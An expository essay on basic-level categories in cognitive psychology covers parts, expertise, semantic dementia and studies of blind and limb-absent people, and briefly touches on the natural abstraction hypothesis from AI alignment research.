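Tversky and Hemenway thought parts could explain why so many measures pick out the same level. The arrangement of an object's parts largely determines its shape, so things with the same parts have similar outlines. People also direct most of their movements at parts. They sit on the seat of a chair and lean against its back, and they peel a banana and eat the pulp. So people use similar movements with things that have the same parts. If people see and handle two sorts of thing differently, they will probably want different names for them.

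In their view, shape alone would not provide the same link between how an object looks and what it is for. An object's outline changes as a person walks around it, but its parts and their arrangement stay the same. Some important parts, such as the drawers of a bureau, hardly affect the outline at all. Parts also explain more about use than outline does. Someone who recognises a handle and a blade on an unfamiliar tool can guess how to hold it and what it does.

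### Counting the parts

Tversky and Hemenway first went back to the attribute lists that Rosch's students had written and separated the parts from the other attributes. To count as a part, an attribute had to name a segment smaller than the whole, fit a sentence such as "a saw has a blade", and be called a part by most of a group of judges who did not know the purpose of the study. The judges also counted materials, such as the wood of a guitar, but these made up only 9% of the parts.

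They then collected similar lists for plants and animals. The table gives the percentage of attributes that were parts, before and after judges added or removed attributes.

| Categories | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, corrected lists | 20% | 64% | 60% |
| Objects, original lists | 38% | 66% | 58% |
| Plants and animals, corrected lists | 40% | 52% | 38% |
| Plants and animals, original lists | 25% | 70% | 46% |

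The superordinate percentages for objects are unreliable because people listed so few attributes at that level. But the number of parts they listed rose much more steeply from the superordinate to the basic level than the number of other attributes did.

In the original lists, people gave fewer parts for a desk lamp than for a lamp, although they must have known that a desk lamp has a bulb. Tversky and Hemenway suggested that people mention what distinguishes a thing from the alternatives they have in mind. For example, someone describing a tree mentions its trunk because grass has none, but someone describing a pine mentions its needles because other trees also have trunks. The lists therefore partly reflect what people think is worth saying, which is a reason for caution about any theory that relies on them.

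Two further studies looked at how categories at the same level differ from one another. In the first, Tversky and Hemenway counted how many of 20 basic categories had each attribute, using separate sets of 20 for clothing, furniture, vehicles and weapons. For vehicles, the median part belonged to three categories and the median attribute of any other kind to six. For furniture, the figures were one and two. Parts distinguished basic categories better than other attributes did.

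Although a chair differs from a table mainly in its parts, categories at the subordinate level, such as card tables and picnic tables, differ mainly in other attributes. Among ten kinds of table, the median part belonged to nine kinds and the median non-part attribute to only two. For ten kinds of chair, the figures were 5.5 and 3.

### Why living things were a harder test

Furniture in general has few common parts, which is not very surprising, since people group furniture largely by use. But people classify living things by bodily form at every level. Animals in general have eyes, and plants have stems and roots. People could easily have listed as many parts for *animal* as for *bird*, in which case parts would not have explained why *bird* is special.

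People listed some parts even for plants and animals in general. In the corrected lists, parts made up 40% of the attributes at that level, twice the figure for objects. But the percentage still peaked at the level of bird, fish, tree and flower, and the peak was much sharper in the original lists. People also listed parts earlier at this basic level, putting 71% of them in the first half of their lists, compared with about half at the levels above and below. When they listed parts for particular species or varieties, they added a description, as in "red petals", 34% of the time, compared with 10% at the basic level.

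Counting only parts therefore puts the basic level for American students at *tree*, *fish* and *bird*, where Rosch and colleagues had put it. When Tversky and Hemenway counted all attributes, the number rose too gradually from level to level to identify a basic level for living things. So the result for living things depends on counting parts separately, although Tversky and Hemenway had predicted that parts would matter most.

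Trees were also an exception in the study of subordinates. Among ten kinds each of flower, bird and fish, the median part belonged to all ten. Among ten kinds of tree, including palms, pines and bamboo, the median part belonged to only three, no more than the median attribute that was not a part. If parts determine which categories are basic, someone who knew trees well might therefore treat *oak* and *pine* as basic, as Berlin thought many peoples do.

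### The dispute of 1991

These studies show that parts are associated with the basic level, but not that parts cause its advantage. Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, distinguished two explanations: the mind might prefer to build categories around shared parts, or it might have no such preference, and the members of the most useful categories in the world might happen to share parts.

To separate the two, Murphy needed middle-level categories whose members had a lot in common, but not parts. He cut 16 rectangles out of coloured paper and arranged them in three levels. The two broadest categories differed only in colour, with blue or yellow rectangles in one and red or green in the other. The middle categories differed in the rectangles' edges and the patterns inside them. One, for example, had wavy edges and solid squares. The narrowest differed in a single detail, such as whether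 the circles inside were large or small.

For the rectangles, people listed an average of 1.0 features for superordinate categories, 6.75 for basic ones and 7.6 for subordinate ones, a pattern similar to that for real objects. But four judges found only 0.5, 1.25 and 1.9 parts at those levels. The rectangles therefore gained less than one part between the superordinate and basic levels, whereas real objects gain more than five.

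The middle level still had an advantage. Two rectangles from the same middle category got an average similarity rating of 6.5 out of 9, compared with 2.2 for two that shared only the broad category. Another 18 students learned nonsense names for all the categories. They then took 688 milliseconds to confirm that a rectangle belonged to a category at the middle level, 776 at the narrowest and 779 at the broadest.

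Murphy then turned to the fictitious tools from his earlier work with Edward Smith, which did have distinctive parts at the middle level. In one experiment, he gave each middle category its own colour and surface pattern, and the middle level's speed advantage over the narrowest level grew from 51 to 278 milliseconds. In another, he gave each of the two broad categories its own colour, size, pattern and type of edge. People now confirmed the broad categories in 854 milliseconds and the middle ones in 881, a difference that could be due to chance. He concluded that parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a basic level. In his view, a category needs to be informative and easy to distinguish from its neighbours, whatever attributes make it so.

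Tversky and Hemenway (1991), in *Parts and the basic level in natural categories and artificial stimuli*, replied that the rectangles looked like postage stamps. They had no use, they all had the same shape, and colour alone defined the broadest categories, whereas people define furniture or tools mainly by function. In these respects all three levels were more like subordinate categories. For the tools, Tversky and Hemenway compared the first change to painting every chair green with red stripes and every table blue with yellow dots. People would then take longer to tell an armchair from a kitchen chair, but *chair* would not be any more basic. They also thought it pointless to look for necessary and sufficient conditions, since human categories seldom have them.

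Murphy (1991), in *More on parts in object concepts*, answered that being easy to tell apart was exactly his explanation. He also defended the rectangles. They had produced the usual pattern in feature lists, similarity ratings and speed, which would be odd if they were too strange to have a basic level. He thought it unfair to object that they had no functions or distinctive parts, because he had removed those to find out whether they mattered. He conceded that the rectangles were unnatural and wanted the experiments repeated with more realistic objects.

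Murphy was right that a middle level can have an advantage without distinctive parts. The rectangles show this, and other artificial categories support the broader idea that the distribution of attributes is enough. Pansky and Koriat (2004) describe the advantages in such experiments as comparable to those for natural categories, and conclude that short or common names cannot be the only cause. The lists that Tversky and Hemenway used also contain a natural example. The list for grapes added four attributes to the three for fruit, and none of the four is a part: grapes are juicy, come in bunches, make wine and grow on a vine.

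But the rectangles had no uses, so they could not show why the looks of real objects agree with the movements people make when using them. Parts remain a good explanation of that agreement. Murphy thought that parts might matter at an earlier stage, because the visual system may pick them out automatically and supply them to a learning process that does not favor parts over other attributes.

### Do children need parts first?

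If people built their first categories out of parts, young children should be good at recognising parts. Kimchi (1993), in *Basic-level categorization and part-whole perception in children*, tested 40 children at a kibbutz school. In one task, they sorted five photographs into two groups, such as three birds and two cars. In another, they chose which two of three parts belonged to the same kind of thing, such as a beak and a wing rather than a tyre. In a third, they matched drawings of single parts to photographs of whole objects.

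The three-year-olds sorted whole objects correctly 65% of the time, but were correct only 52% of the time when sorting parts and 42% when matching them. Children of about five and a half scored 94%, 68% and 75%. Kimchi concluded that children probably do not need to understand parts before they can form basic categories. She described the youngest group's results with parts as no better than chance, but random choices would give only about 33% for sorting and 20% for matching. That group had only 11 children, so the experiment could easily have missed some real ability. Kimchi also noted that a child may recognise a beak more easily on a bird than by itself.

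Young children can use an object's parts to decide whether a name applies to it when they know what the parts do. In *The role of the structure of parts and of the overall object* (2006), three- and five-year-olds learned the name and function of a new object. They extended the name to objects that kept only the part that performed the function, but not to objects without a working one. They relied more than adults did on whether the part looked the same.

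### Handles, seats, wings and wheels

The movements Rosch's students described were mostly ones they made with manufactured objects, which people design for people. Tversky and Hemenway recognised this but argued that parts would have functions even without human users. Leaves and a trunk do different things for a tree, as legs and a trunk do for an elephant. A car's wheels also behave differently from its engine, regardless of who observes them.

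The names of parts can make them seem more closely connected to the human body than they are. Chairs and tables have "legs", but these hold up the furniture whether or not anyone is using it. A better way to judge the connection is by what a part has to fit to work.

| Part | What it has to fit | For a creature without hands |
|---|---|---|
| Handle of a saw, switch of a lamp | A hand or fingers | Still visible, but of no use unless a mouth, foot or trunk can work it |
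| Seat and back of a chair | Hips, knees and a back | Unchanged if the creature can sit |
| Blade of a knife | The material it cuts | Still sharp, but perhaps impossible to wield |
| Wheel of a car, legs of a table | The rest of the object | Unchanged |
| Wing of a bird, leaf of a tree | The life of the bird or tree | Unchanged |

Lakoff and Johnson write in *The Embodied Mind* that how animals categorise depends on their senses and on their ability to move and manipulate objects. In categorising living things, the senses seem to matter much more than manipulation. Petals, fins and beaks do not have to fit a human body, yet the original lists for living things had the sharpest peak at the basic level, so such a peak doesn't require parts made for human hands. But the lists came from human observers, who may notice different parts from those another animal would.

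Manufactured objects depend more on the body, but not all to the same extent. A creature without hands could use a chair just as people do if it had hips and knees. It could not use a saw as people do, though the handle would still be a clue that the object was a saw or something like it, and would show where a person was likely to pick it up.

Even so, a creature without hands might have reason to distinguish a saw from a hammer, because they differ mainly at the end away from the handle, where a saw has teeth and a hammer has a heavy head. But the creature might have less reason to group them together as tools, since both have handles and grasping was the only kind of movement that Rosch's students reported for tools in general.

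## What would tell the views apart, and the case of experts

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from research in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. John Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) states it as three claims. The first is that a short summary of a thing usually contains everything about it that matters "far away", meaning at a distance in space, time or some other sense. For example, a chair has an enormous number of atoms, but someone planning where to put it tomorrow needs to know only its size, shape, weight and position. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, though Wentworth's slides on the subject limit this to "most human concepts". The third is that a wide variety of minds, however they are built, will learn roughly the same concepts.

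If the hypothesis is true, AI systems will tend to learn the concepts people use to say what they want, which would make alignment much easier. Wentworth planned to test it with simulations and mathematical proofs. He hoped eventually to have an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that could identify the abstractions in any environment.

The hypothesis covers which concepts a mind has, but not which of them it favours. A learner could have *furniture*, *chair* and *kitchen chair* and prefer any of the three. Explaining the basic level requires adding that the same facts about the world also make one of these concepts more useful than the others, as measures like category utility suggest.

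No two people meet the same set of dogs, but nearly everyone ends up with much the same concept of a dog. This agreement between people looks like good evidence for the hypothesis, but Medin and Atran explain it differently in *The Native Mind*. They think evolution has constrained how people learn about living things, so that different experiences lead to the same result.

Disagreement between people could count against the hypothesis. In a comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, one reader objected that cultures and academic fields form different abstractions, even though all humans have nearly identical cognitive architectures. If such similar minds can diverge, very different ones might diverge more. But the reader's examples were colour words and abstract concepts, and people may well agree more about dogs and chairs.

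### Why agreement between people settles little

People live in the same world, but they also have similar bodies and senses, and brains with the same evolutionary history. They use objects designed for human hands, and many of their languages have influenced one another. Any of these could explain why they agree.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that the world or the body decides which level people favour. New evidence changes the odds as follows:

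new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the world decides) ÷ P(evidence if the body decides)

If the probability that people will agree is 0.95 under both views, finding that they do multiplies the odds between the views by 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, so the odds stay even. Surveying more human communities will not change them if the results are equally likely under both views.

Now suppose the learner has a very different body, or none. The probability that it will favour the same level as people might be 0.8 if the world view is right and only 0.3 if the body view is right. If the two views start out equally likely, finding agreement would raise the probability of the world view to about 73% (odds of 8 to 3), and finding disagreement would lower it to about 22% (odds of 2 to 7).

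The learner also has to be independent of people. If a network learned from pictures that people had labelled "dog" and "chair", the body view would predict agreement too, because the labels came from people with bodies. If the probability of agreement under the body view were 0.75, finding agreement would move the odds only to 16 to 15. The calculation also treats the two views as the only possibilities, when both could be partly right.

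The comparison should include at least two other views. On the evolved-brain view, natural selection has prepared the brain to divide up the world in certain ways, whatever a person's own body and experience. On the knowledge view, people favour the level at which they have learned to tell things apart and talk about them. The table simplifies each view's predictions, and "same level" in it means the level most people favour.

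| Learner | Body | World | Evolved brain | Knowledge and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Same level | Same level, unless they notice more attributes | Same level | A more specific level in their own field |
| People born blind | Same level for things they handle | Same level if touch and hearing reveal the same clusters | Same level | Same level, learned from other people |
| People born without hands | Perhaps a different level for tools | Same level | Same level | Same level |
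| Animals | A different level where their bodies differ | Same level if they detect similar attributes | Same level only if their brains evolved similar divisions | Depends on what they have learned |
| Image-trained networks | No reason to favour the same level unless labels supply it | Same level, even without labels | No reason to favour the same level | The level of the labels |
| Robots | Depends on their limbs and grippers | Same level, given good enough sensors | No reason to favour the same level | The level their tasks require |
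| Text-trained models | Same level, but only by copying people | Same level, as far as text reflects the world | Same level, but only by copying people | Same level as the people who wrote the text |

Text-trained models are the least useful for choosing between the views, because all four views predict that these models will resemble people. People born without hands provide a better test of the body view, at least for tools. Experts are useful because they have the same kind of body and brain as everyone else but know much more about one subject.

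### Experts on dogs and birds

Rosch and colleagues noticed that one of their subjects, an aeroplane mechanic, answered questions about aeroplanes quite differently from the others. They wondered whether someone who studied fish for a living would list as many attributes for *trout* as other people list for *chair*. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested this idea with 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers in each of three experiments. All had at least ten years' experience, and none was an expert in both fields. The researchers could therefore compare each person's answers as an expert in one field and as a novice in the other.

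In the first experiment, people had two minutes to list the attributes of each category, including *animal*, *dog*, *bird*, four breeds of dog and four kinds of bird. Tanaka and Taylor counted only new attributes, so if someone listed wings for *bird*, wings did not count again for *robin*. The third experiment used Rosch's task of matching names to pictures, with written names. The table gives the average number of new attributes (behaviours, parts, and size or colour combined) and the average time for correct matches.

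| | Dog experts, dogs | Dog experts, birds | Bird experts, birds | Bird experts, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attributes, basic | 7.7 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| New attributes, subordinate | 7.8 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Time, superordinate | 753 ms | 826 ms | 704 ms | 665 ms |
| Time, basic | 630 ms | 737 ms | 616 ms | 638 ms |
| Time, subordinate | 608 ms | 824 ms | 635 ms | 731 ms |

Outside their field, the experts behaved like Rosch's students. They listed fewer new attributes for a specific breed or kind of bird than for *dog* or *bird*, and they took about 90 milliseconds longer to confirm the specific name than the basic one. In their own field, both differences almost disappeared. The experts knew no more than the novices about what dogs or birds have in common, but they knew more about each breed or kind. About three-quarters of the attributes they listed at this level applied to only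 one of the four kinds, so most of them would help to tell the kinds apart.

In the second experiment, dog and bird experts named 86 pictures of common things, including four dogs and four birds, as quickly as possible. In their own field, they gave a specific name such as "robin" 57% of the time and a basic name 43% of the time. Outside it, they gave specific names only 21% of the time, even though they nearly always knew them. Bird experts used specific names for 74% of the birds, while dog experts used them for only 40% of the dogs.

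Tanaka and Taylor concluded that expertise makes the subordinate level easier to use, so that experts no longer favour the basic level as strongly in naming and recognition. They did not conclude that *robin* had replaced *bird* as the basic level. By Rosch's definitions, *dog* is still the basic level for a dog expert, because dogs still look more like one another than like cats.

These results rule out the idea that the human body alone determines which level people favour, because the same person favoured the basic level for dogs but not for birds, or the reverse. The results also rule out a simple version of the world view, since robins and crows are equally different whether a birdwatcher or a dog breeder sees them. But the world view can explain the results if it depends on the attributes a person notices. Learning to notice what distinguishes robins from crows makes the name "robin"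 more informative, so a measure like category utility should give the subordinate level a higher score.

Non-experts, too, are sometimes faster at a more specific level than the basic one. People usually recognise a penguin as a penguin faster than as a bird, because it looks so unlike other birds. D'Lauro, Tanaka and Curran (2008) confirmed that people can also be faster to identify a particular person than to recognise a face at the basic level. When they made the faces more alike, people were again faster at the basic level. So the fastest level of recognition also depends on what a person has to distinguish a thing from.

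### Oaks and trees

Knowledge like that of Tanaka and Taylor's birdwatchers is ordinary among many rural peoples. In 1978 Janet Dougherty reported that the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico usually identify common plants and animals at the level of *oak*, not *tree*. An earlier study by Brian Stross found that Tzeltal children also learn the more specific plant names first. Dougherty suggested that people in industrial societies once used this level too, but lost much of their knowledge of particular plants as they lost contact with nature, so that *tree* became the most useful level for people like the city students.

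However, the preferred level for naming may differ from the preferred level for reasoning. In *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997) asked 12 Itzaj Maya elders in the Guatemalan rainforest and 21 young people from Michigan how far they would generalise a biological fact. For example, if all red oaks have a certain protein, do all oaks have it, and do all trees? The Itzaj answered similar questions about diseases of local plants and animals. Both groups were much more willing to generalise from a kind of oak to all oaks than from oaks to all trees. The young people from Michigan made some extra use of the level of *tree*, which fits Dougherty's idea, but Atran and colleagues considered this a secondary effect.

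People who know little about oaks may still expect them to have a lot in common beneath the surface. Atran and colleagues think that people everywhere assume each kind like oak has a hidden nature, and that this assumption may be a product of evolution. Two groups with very different knowledge favoured the same level, which is a problem for the knowledge view. But the names may have influenced the answers. "Red oak" contains the word "oak", while "oak" does not contain "tree", and many of the Itzaj names worked the same way. Someone who knew nothing about the plants could have used this clue.

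### The embodiment reply

A defender of the embodiment account can reply that experts differ from novices in how they perceive and handle things, as well as in what they know. Lakoff's account depends on perception and handling, and both can change with practice. A dog groomer handles a poodle differently from a beagle, and an experienced birdwatcher notices the shape of a beak that other people would miss. On this reply, experts have the same anatomy as everyone else but have learned to use it differently.

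This is a reasonable reply to the claim that expertise disproves the embodiment account. But if handling mattered most, dog experts should have changed more than birdwatchers, who spend much of their time looking at birds they never touch. In naming, the birdwatchers changed more. They also listed more behaviours and habitats for particular kinds of bird than the novices, an average of 5.1 compared with 3.2, and people can learn most of these by watching or reading.

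The comparison is not entirely fair to the dog experts. Tanaka and Taylor point out that dog experts usually train, groom or breed only one or two breeds, and only one of the participants had worked with the breeds in the naming experiment. Identifying species is also a birdwatcher's main skill, whereas a dog breeder seldom needs to identify a dog's breed. So the experiment did not really test whether handling a breed makes its name come to mind more easily.

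The embodiment account could also count trained eyesight as part of the body. That would explain the birdwatchers, but it would make the account hard to distinguish from the knowledge view. Both would predict that people favour a more specific level once they have learned to see the differences. A better test would compare groomers with people who had learned the same breeds from photographs. If both groups could tell the breeds apart equally well, but the groomers were quicker to use specific names for breeds they had handled, then handling itself would have an effect.

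### When "animal" comes before "dog"

Unlike experts, people with semantic dementia gradually lose knowledge of what words and objects mean, because this brain disease damages the front of the temporal lobes. If people had to recognise a thing as a bird before they could recognise it as an animal, patients who could no longer recognise a bird as a bird should also have trouble recognising it as an animal.

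Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, found that patients with impaired knowledge of concepts were more accurate with superordinate names than with basic ones. A related poster by Rogers, Watling and colleagues, *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification*, describes nine patients who read a name such as "kingfisher", "bird" or "animal" and then judged, without time pressure, whether a picture matched it. The two mildest cases still did best with basic names, but the six most severe did reliably worse with "bird" than with "animal". None of the groups was impaired with the most general names.

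Rogers and Patterson explain this with a neural network that represents each thing as a pattern of activity. The patterns connect how a thing looks, how people act on it and what they call it. All birds have similar patterns, so learning to call a canary a "bird" also helps the network name robins. Learning the name "canary" is harder, because robins have nearly the same pattern but a different name. "Animal" covers very different patterns, so learning it for canaries helps little with dogs. The network therefore learns the basic name best.

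Damage distorts the patterns. Suppose the network can produce "canary" for any pattern within 1 unit of the correct one, "bird" for any within 5 units and "animal" for any within 20. A distortion of 3 units would lose "canary" but leave "bird", and a distortion of 10 units would leave only "animal". The numbers are invented, but they show how the easiest name to learn isn't necessarily the one that best survives damage.

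The same model predicts that healthy people should do better with "animal" than with "bird" if they have to answer early enough. As the network processes a picture, its activity reaches the broad region for animals before it settles among the birds, so "animal" begins to activate first, although "bird" then overtakes it. To test this, the researchers had healthy volunteers respond exactly on the last of four evenly spaced beeps, and varied how long before that beep the picture appeared. When people had as much time as they normally took with basic names, they did best with those names. With 250 milliseconds less, the advantage over superordinate names disappeared, and with 400 milliseconds less, it reversed.

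The correct prediction is good evidence that people do not need to recognise a bird as a bird before they can recognise it as an animal. It is less useful for deciding whether basic-level categories come from the body or the world. The model's patterns include information about action, but its explanation depends only on how similar the patterns are. Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, account for the same results with a simpler theory, in which good categories are those that give the shortest description of which things resemble which. Their theory doesn't specify whether the resemblance comes from how things look or how people use them.

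*The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* found that people who see photographs very briefly can also take longer to spot a dog than to spot any animal, but only when they have to distinguish the dog from other animals. Each photograph appeared for 26 milliseconds, and people released a button if they saw the target. They took an average of 395 milliseconds to respond when looking for any animal. When looking for dogs, they took 391 milliseconds if none of the other photographs contained animals, 459 if half did, and 478 if all did. People looking for dogs also responded by mistake to 38.5% of the bears.

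It also matters that people looked for the same category in one photograph after another. *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* (Palmeri and Mack, 2015) describes experiments that varied this separately from viewing time. The basic-level advantage disappeared only when the pictures were brief and people kept looking for categories at the same level. When the pictures were equally brief but the levels were mixed, people were still fastest at the basic level. More recent work has again found a superordinate advantage, including an experiment with 20 people in *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*, so the effect seems real, but it depends on the task.

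This also affects comparisons with animals and networks. If a pigeon or a network only has to distinguish dogs from cars, it can succeed with a category as broad as *animal*. To find out whether it groups things at the level of *dog*, researchers also have to show it cats and bears.

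## People born blind and people born without hands

If seeing or handling things helps to form a concept, people born blind or without hands should have different concepts. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of such tests, sets out the reasoning for people born without arms. If a task depends on mentally re-enacting arm movements, they should do measurably worse at it than other people. If they do just as well, the task doesn't require the re-enactment.

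Researchers can test different parts of the embodiment account by studying people born blind and people born without hands. People born blind sit on chairs like everyone else but have never seen one, while people born without hands may never have used a hammer, although they can see one.

### Robins, barns and sparkles

The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis use the name "different-body/different-concepts hypothesis" for the idea that a creature's senses and body limit the concepts it can have. Hauptman, Elli and colleagues tested this idea in *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025) with 21 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults of similar age and education. Everyone wore a blindfold in a brain scanner, listened to pairs of words and rated how similar their meanings were from 1 to 4.

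Some pairs named animals, which sighted people know largely by sight, and others named places. Other pairs were verbs, including verbs for light, such as "to glow" and "to sparkle", which describe things people can perceive only with their eyes. The researchers averaged each group's ratings and calculated how closely the averages agreed.

| Words | Example of a pair | Correlation between blind and sighted people |
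|---|---|---|
| Animals | the robin, the owl | 0.70 |
| Places | the barn, the garage | 0.86 |
| Light verbs | to glow, to sparkle | 0.85 |
| Verbs for sounds and for hand and mouth actions | to gnaw, to bite | 0.88 |

The two groups agreed least about animals, which fits the hypothesis. But they agreed about the light verbs nearly as well as about the other verbs. Under the hypothesis, they should have agreed even less about light than about animals, because people can't hear or touch a sparkle.

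Hauptman and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how easily people can learn the distinctions from language. Verbs for light differ mainly in how bright the light is and whether it comes and goes. Birds differ in many arbitrary details of shape, colour and size, which are harder to put into words. The sighted participants, who mostly lived in or around Baltimore, may also have known little about sparrows and finches except what they look like. Blind and sighted people who know a lot about animals might agree more.

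These correlations compare group averages, which hide a lot of individual variation. When the researchers compared each person's noun ratings with those of the rest of their group, the average correlation was only 0.23 for blind people and 0.42 for sighted people. They also excluded one blind person whose ratings were unusually different from the group's, which may have made the two groups look slightly more alike.

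For most city people *crow* and *dove* are subordinate categories, so the two groups differed in what they knew below the basic level. Blind people also tended to rate the animals as more alike than sighted people did. They resemble Tanaka and Taylor's novices in this respect, who knew less than the experts about what distinguishes one kind of bird from another. If the comparison holds, blind people might favour *bird* over *crow* even more strongly than sighted people do. The experiment can't show this, because both words in a pair always came from the same category. Nobody had to judge, for example, whether an owl is more like a robin or a fox.

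### Shape and colour without sight

Rosch and colleagues used overlapping outlines as one of their four measures of the basic level, so it matters whether people need sight to know what shape things are. Peelen, He and colleagues (2014), in *Nonvisual and visual object shape representations in occipitotemporal cortex*, gave blind and sighted people the names of 33 familiar objects and asked how similar the objects were in shape. The two groups gave very similar ratings. Blind people can therefore agree with sighted people about the shapes of objects they haven't seen, though they may have learned many of these shapes by touch.

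The researchers also scanned people's brains as they listened to the names. In both groups, objects with similar shapes produced similar patterns of activity in areas that help sighted people recognise objects, even after the researchers accounted for how similar the objects were in feel and meaning. However, blind people's patterns when they heard the names did not match sighted people's patterns when they saw pictures. In *Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex*, Xu, Vignali and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment designed to separate shape from other knowledge about the objects. They also found similar representations of shape in blind and sighted people.

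Blind and sighted people differ more clearly on colour. Hauptman and colleagues report that in a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues, all the sighted participants said carrots were orange, but only about half of the blind participants did. In 2007 Connolly and colleagues found that colour influenced sighted people's judgements of how similar fruits and vegetables were, but not blind people's. Blind people still know a good deal about colour in general, for instance that orange is more like red than like green. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind child, Kelli, who began using words such as "look", "see" and "green" at about the same age as sighted children.

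So people who cannot see lack some of the attributes that sighted people associate with things, as the embodiment account predicts. This need not change their categories, because a carrot still has its shape, crunch and taste, and these may be enough to distinguish it from a potato.

The *dual theory* of concepts is one way to reconcile the similarities with the differences. It holds that a concept has an abstract core that everyone shares and a separate procedure for identifying examples, which depends on the person's senses. In studies where people judged the colours of objects, blind and sighted people used similar brain areas, but sighted people also used visual ones. Hauptman and colleagues note that the theory doesn't explain why sighted people use visual areas for colours but not, in the team's own experiment, for animals or light. If the theory is right, different measures of the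 basic level could give different results in blind people, because matching names to pictures depends heavily on identifying things by sight, while listing attributes depends more on the core.

### Recognising actions without arms

People with upper-limb dysplasia are born with missing or severely shortened arms and hands. They have never made many of the arm movements that other people make, and their brains appear to use the arm area of the motor cortex for neighbouring body parts. If people recognise an action by silently imitating it, those with dysplasia should have trouble recognising what others do with their arms.

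Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested this in eight experiments. Despite some variation, people with dysplasia, who lack typical arms, perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm actions as efficiently as other people. People also tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, but only if an arm could comfortably move there. Researchers had taken this small bias as a sign that viewers simulate the movement with their own arms, but the people with dysplasia showed it too.

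In one experiment, an actress mimed actions such as playing the guitar, with no object in view. Participants first saw a third of a second of each action, then longer and longer clips. The five people with dysplasia needed to see no more of an action than the others did to recognize it. Another experiment used point-light displays, which show only a dozen moving dots marking the actor's joints. Three of the five did worse with arm actions than with other actions, relative to the comparison group, but two did not. The researchers took those two as evidence that vision alone could be enough to recognize actions, even when so little is visible.

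Vannuscorps and Caramazza later changed their minds. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three more people with dysplasia and compared all eight with the original 27 controls. One of the eight also lacked legs. The other seven recognised a median of 10 of the 20 arm actions shown as dots, compared with 14 for the controls. For 20 actions that depended little on the arms, such as walking backwards, the medians were 18 and 17. The person who also lacked legs did worse than the controls on both sets of actions. In ordinary video, all eight recognised nearly all of the arm actions, so they knew the actions well and had trouble recognising them only when they were shown as dots.

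Vannuscorps and Caramazza think silent imitation helps when a display is too unfamiliar to recognise at once. Imitating the movement helps viewers keep it in mind while they work out what it is, much as repeating a phone number helps people remember it. In an earlier study, people born without arms were also worse at remembering hand postures for a few seconds.

The difference between arm actions and other actions was clear (p = 0.008), but the evidence was weaker when the researchers compared the two groups on arm actions alone (Bayes factor 1.6). They accept that people born without arms might have compensated by developing unusually efficient vision, in which case other people might still rely on imitation in everyday conditions. They consider this less likely, partly because some people whose movement is impaired by brain damage in adulthood still recognise actions normally.

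Having hands also affects how people judge pictures of hands. In one common task, people decide whether a picture of a rotated hand shows a left or a right hand, and they take longer when it would be hard to put their own hand in that position. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born with one hand made more errors on this task than two-handed people or amputees. The body therefore influences some judgements about bodies, but a theory of the basic level has to explain how people classify objects such as chairs and hammers.

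### Naming a hammer without using one

The psychologist Agnesa Pillon and colleagues addressed that question more directly in *Is motor knowledge part and parcel of the concepts of manipulable artifacts?*, a study of D.C., a man born without upper limbs. He could not use most of the objects that other people use with their hands, but he regularly used some with his feet. The researchers timed him as he named pictures of both kinds of object. If knowing how to use an object were part of its concept, he should have done better with the objects he used, but the researchers detected no advantage.

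This is probably the most relevant result for tools, because naming is one of the main measures of the basic level. It is a problem for the idea that a person needs the usual movements to have an ordinary concept of a tool. But it comes from only one person, and the study could have missed a small advantage. Barsalou could also reply that D.C. simulates what a tool looks like instead of how it feels to use. The study compared two groups of objects, not two levels, so it doesn't show whether he found *hammer* a more natural name than *tool*.

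*Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2020) reports a similar comparison with verbs. One participant, a man with no left arm and a very short right one, wrote, typed and ate with a fork using his feet, but could not use a hammer or a saw. The other, a woman with shortened arms, drove a car but could not use a needle or a shovel. Both saw a series of French verbs and said as quickly as possible whether each was concrete or abstract. The researchers compared the concrete verbs for actions the person had performed, such as writing, with those for actions the person had never performed, such as shovelling.

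The 20 controls had performed all of these actions, so any difference in their results between the two sets of verbs would come from the words themselves. Compared with the controls, the two people with dysplasia showed no detectable advantage for the actions they had performed. The researchers chose this task because earlier work had shown that people retrieve information about movement while doing it. But someone can tell that shovelling is a concrete action without knowing much about how to shovel, so a more detailed question might have revealed a difference.

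### Inherited domains

Caramazza and Mahon, who argued that activity in motor areas may only follow understanding, think that people with different bodies have similar concepts because humans inherit a brain already organised to deal with certain broad domains, such as animals and tools. In 1998 Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton used this idea to explain why some patients with brain damage lose much of their knowledge of animals but keep their knowledge of artefacts. They argued that natural selection had favoured separate brain systems for animals and plants, since people who could quickly recognise food and predators were more likely to survive.

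In 2009 Mahon, Caramazza and colleagues asked people who had been blind from birth to think about living and non-living things during a brain scan. Sighted people process the two in different parts of the visual cortex, and blind people showed the same division. According to the University of Rochester's *People with Blindness Found to Categorize Objects in Visual Centers of Brain*, Mahon concluded that the brain's organisation "innately anticipates" the kinds of processing that different objects require. The proposed explanation is that part of the visual cortex is connected from birth to areas that control the hands, so it could come to specialise in tools even in someone who has never seen one.

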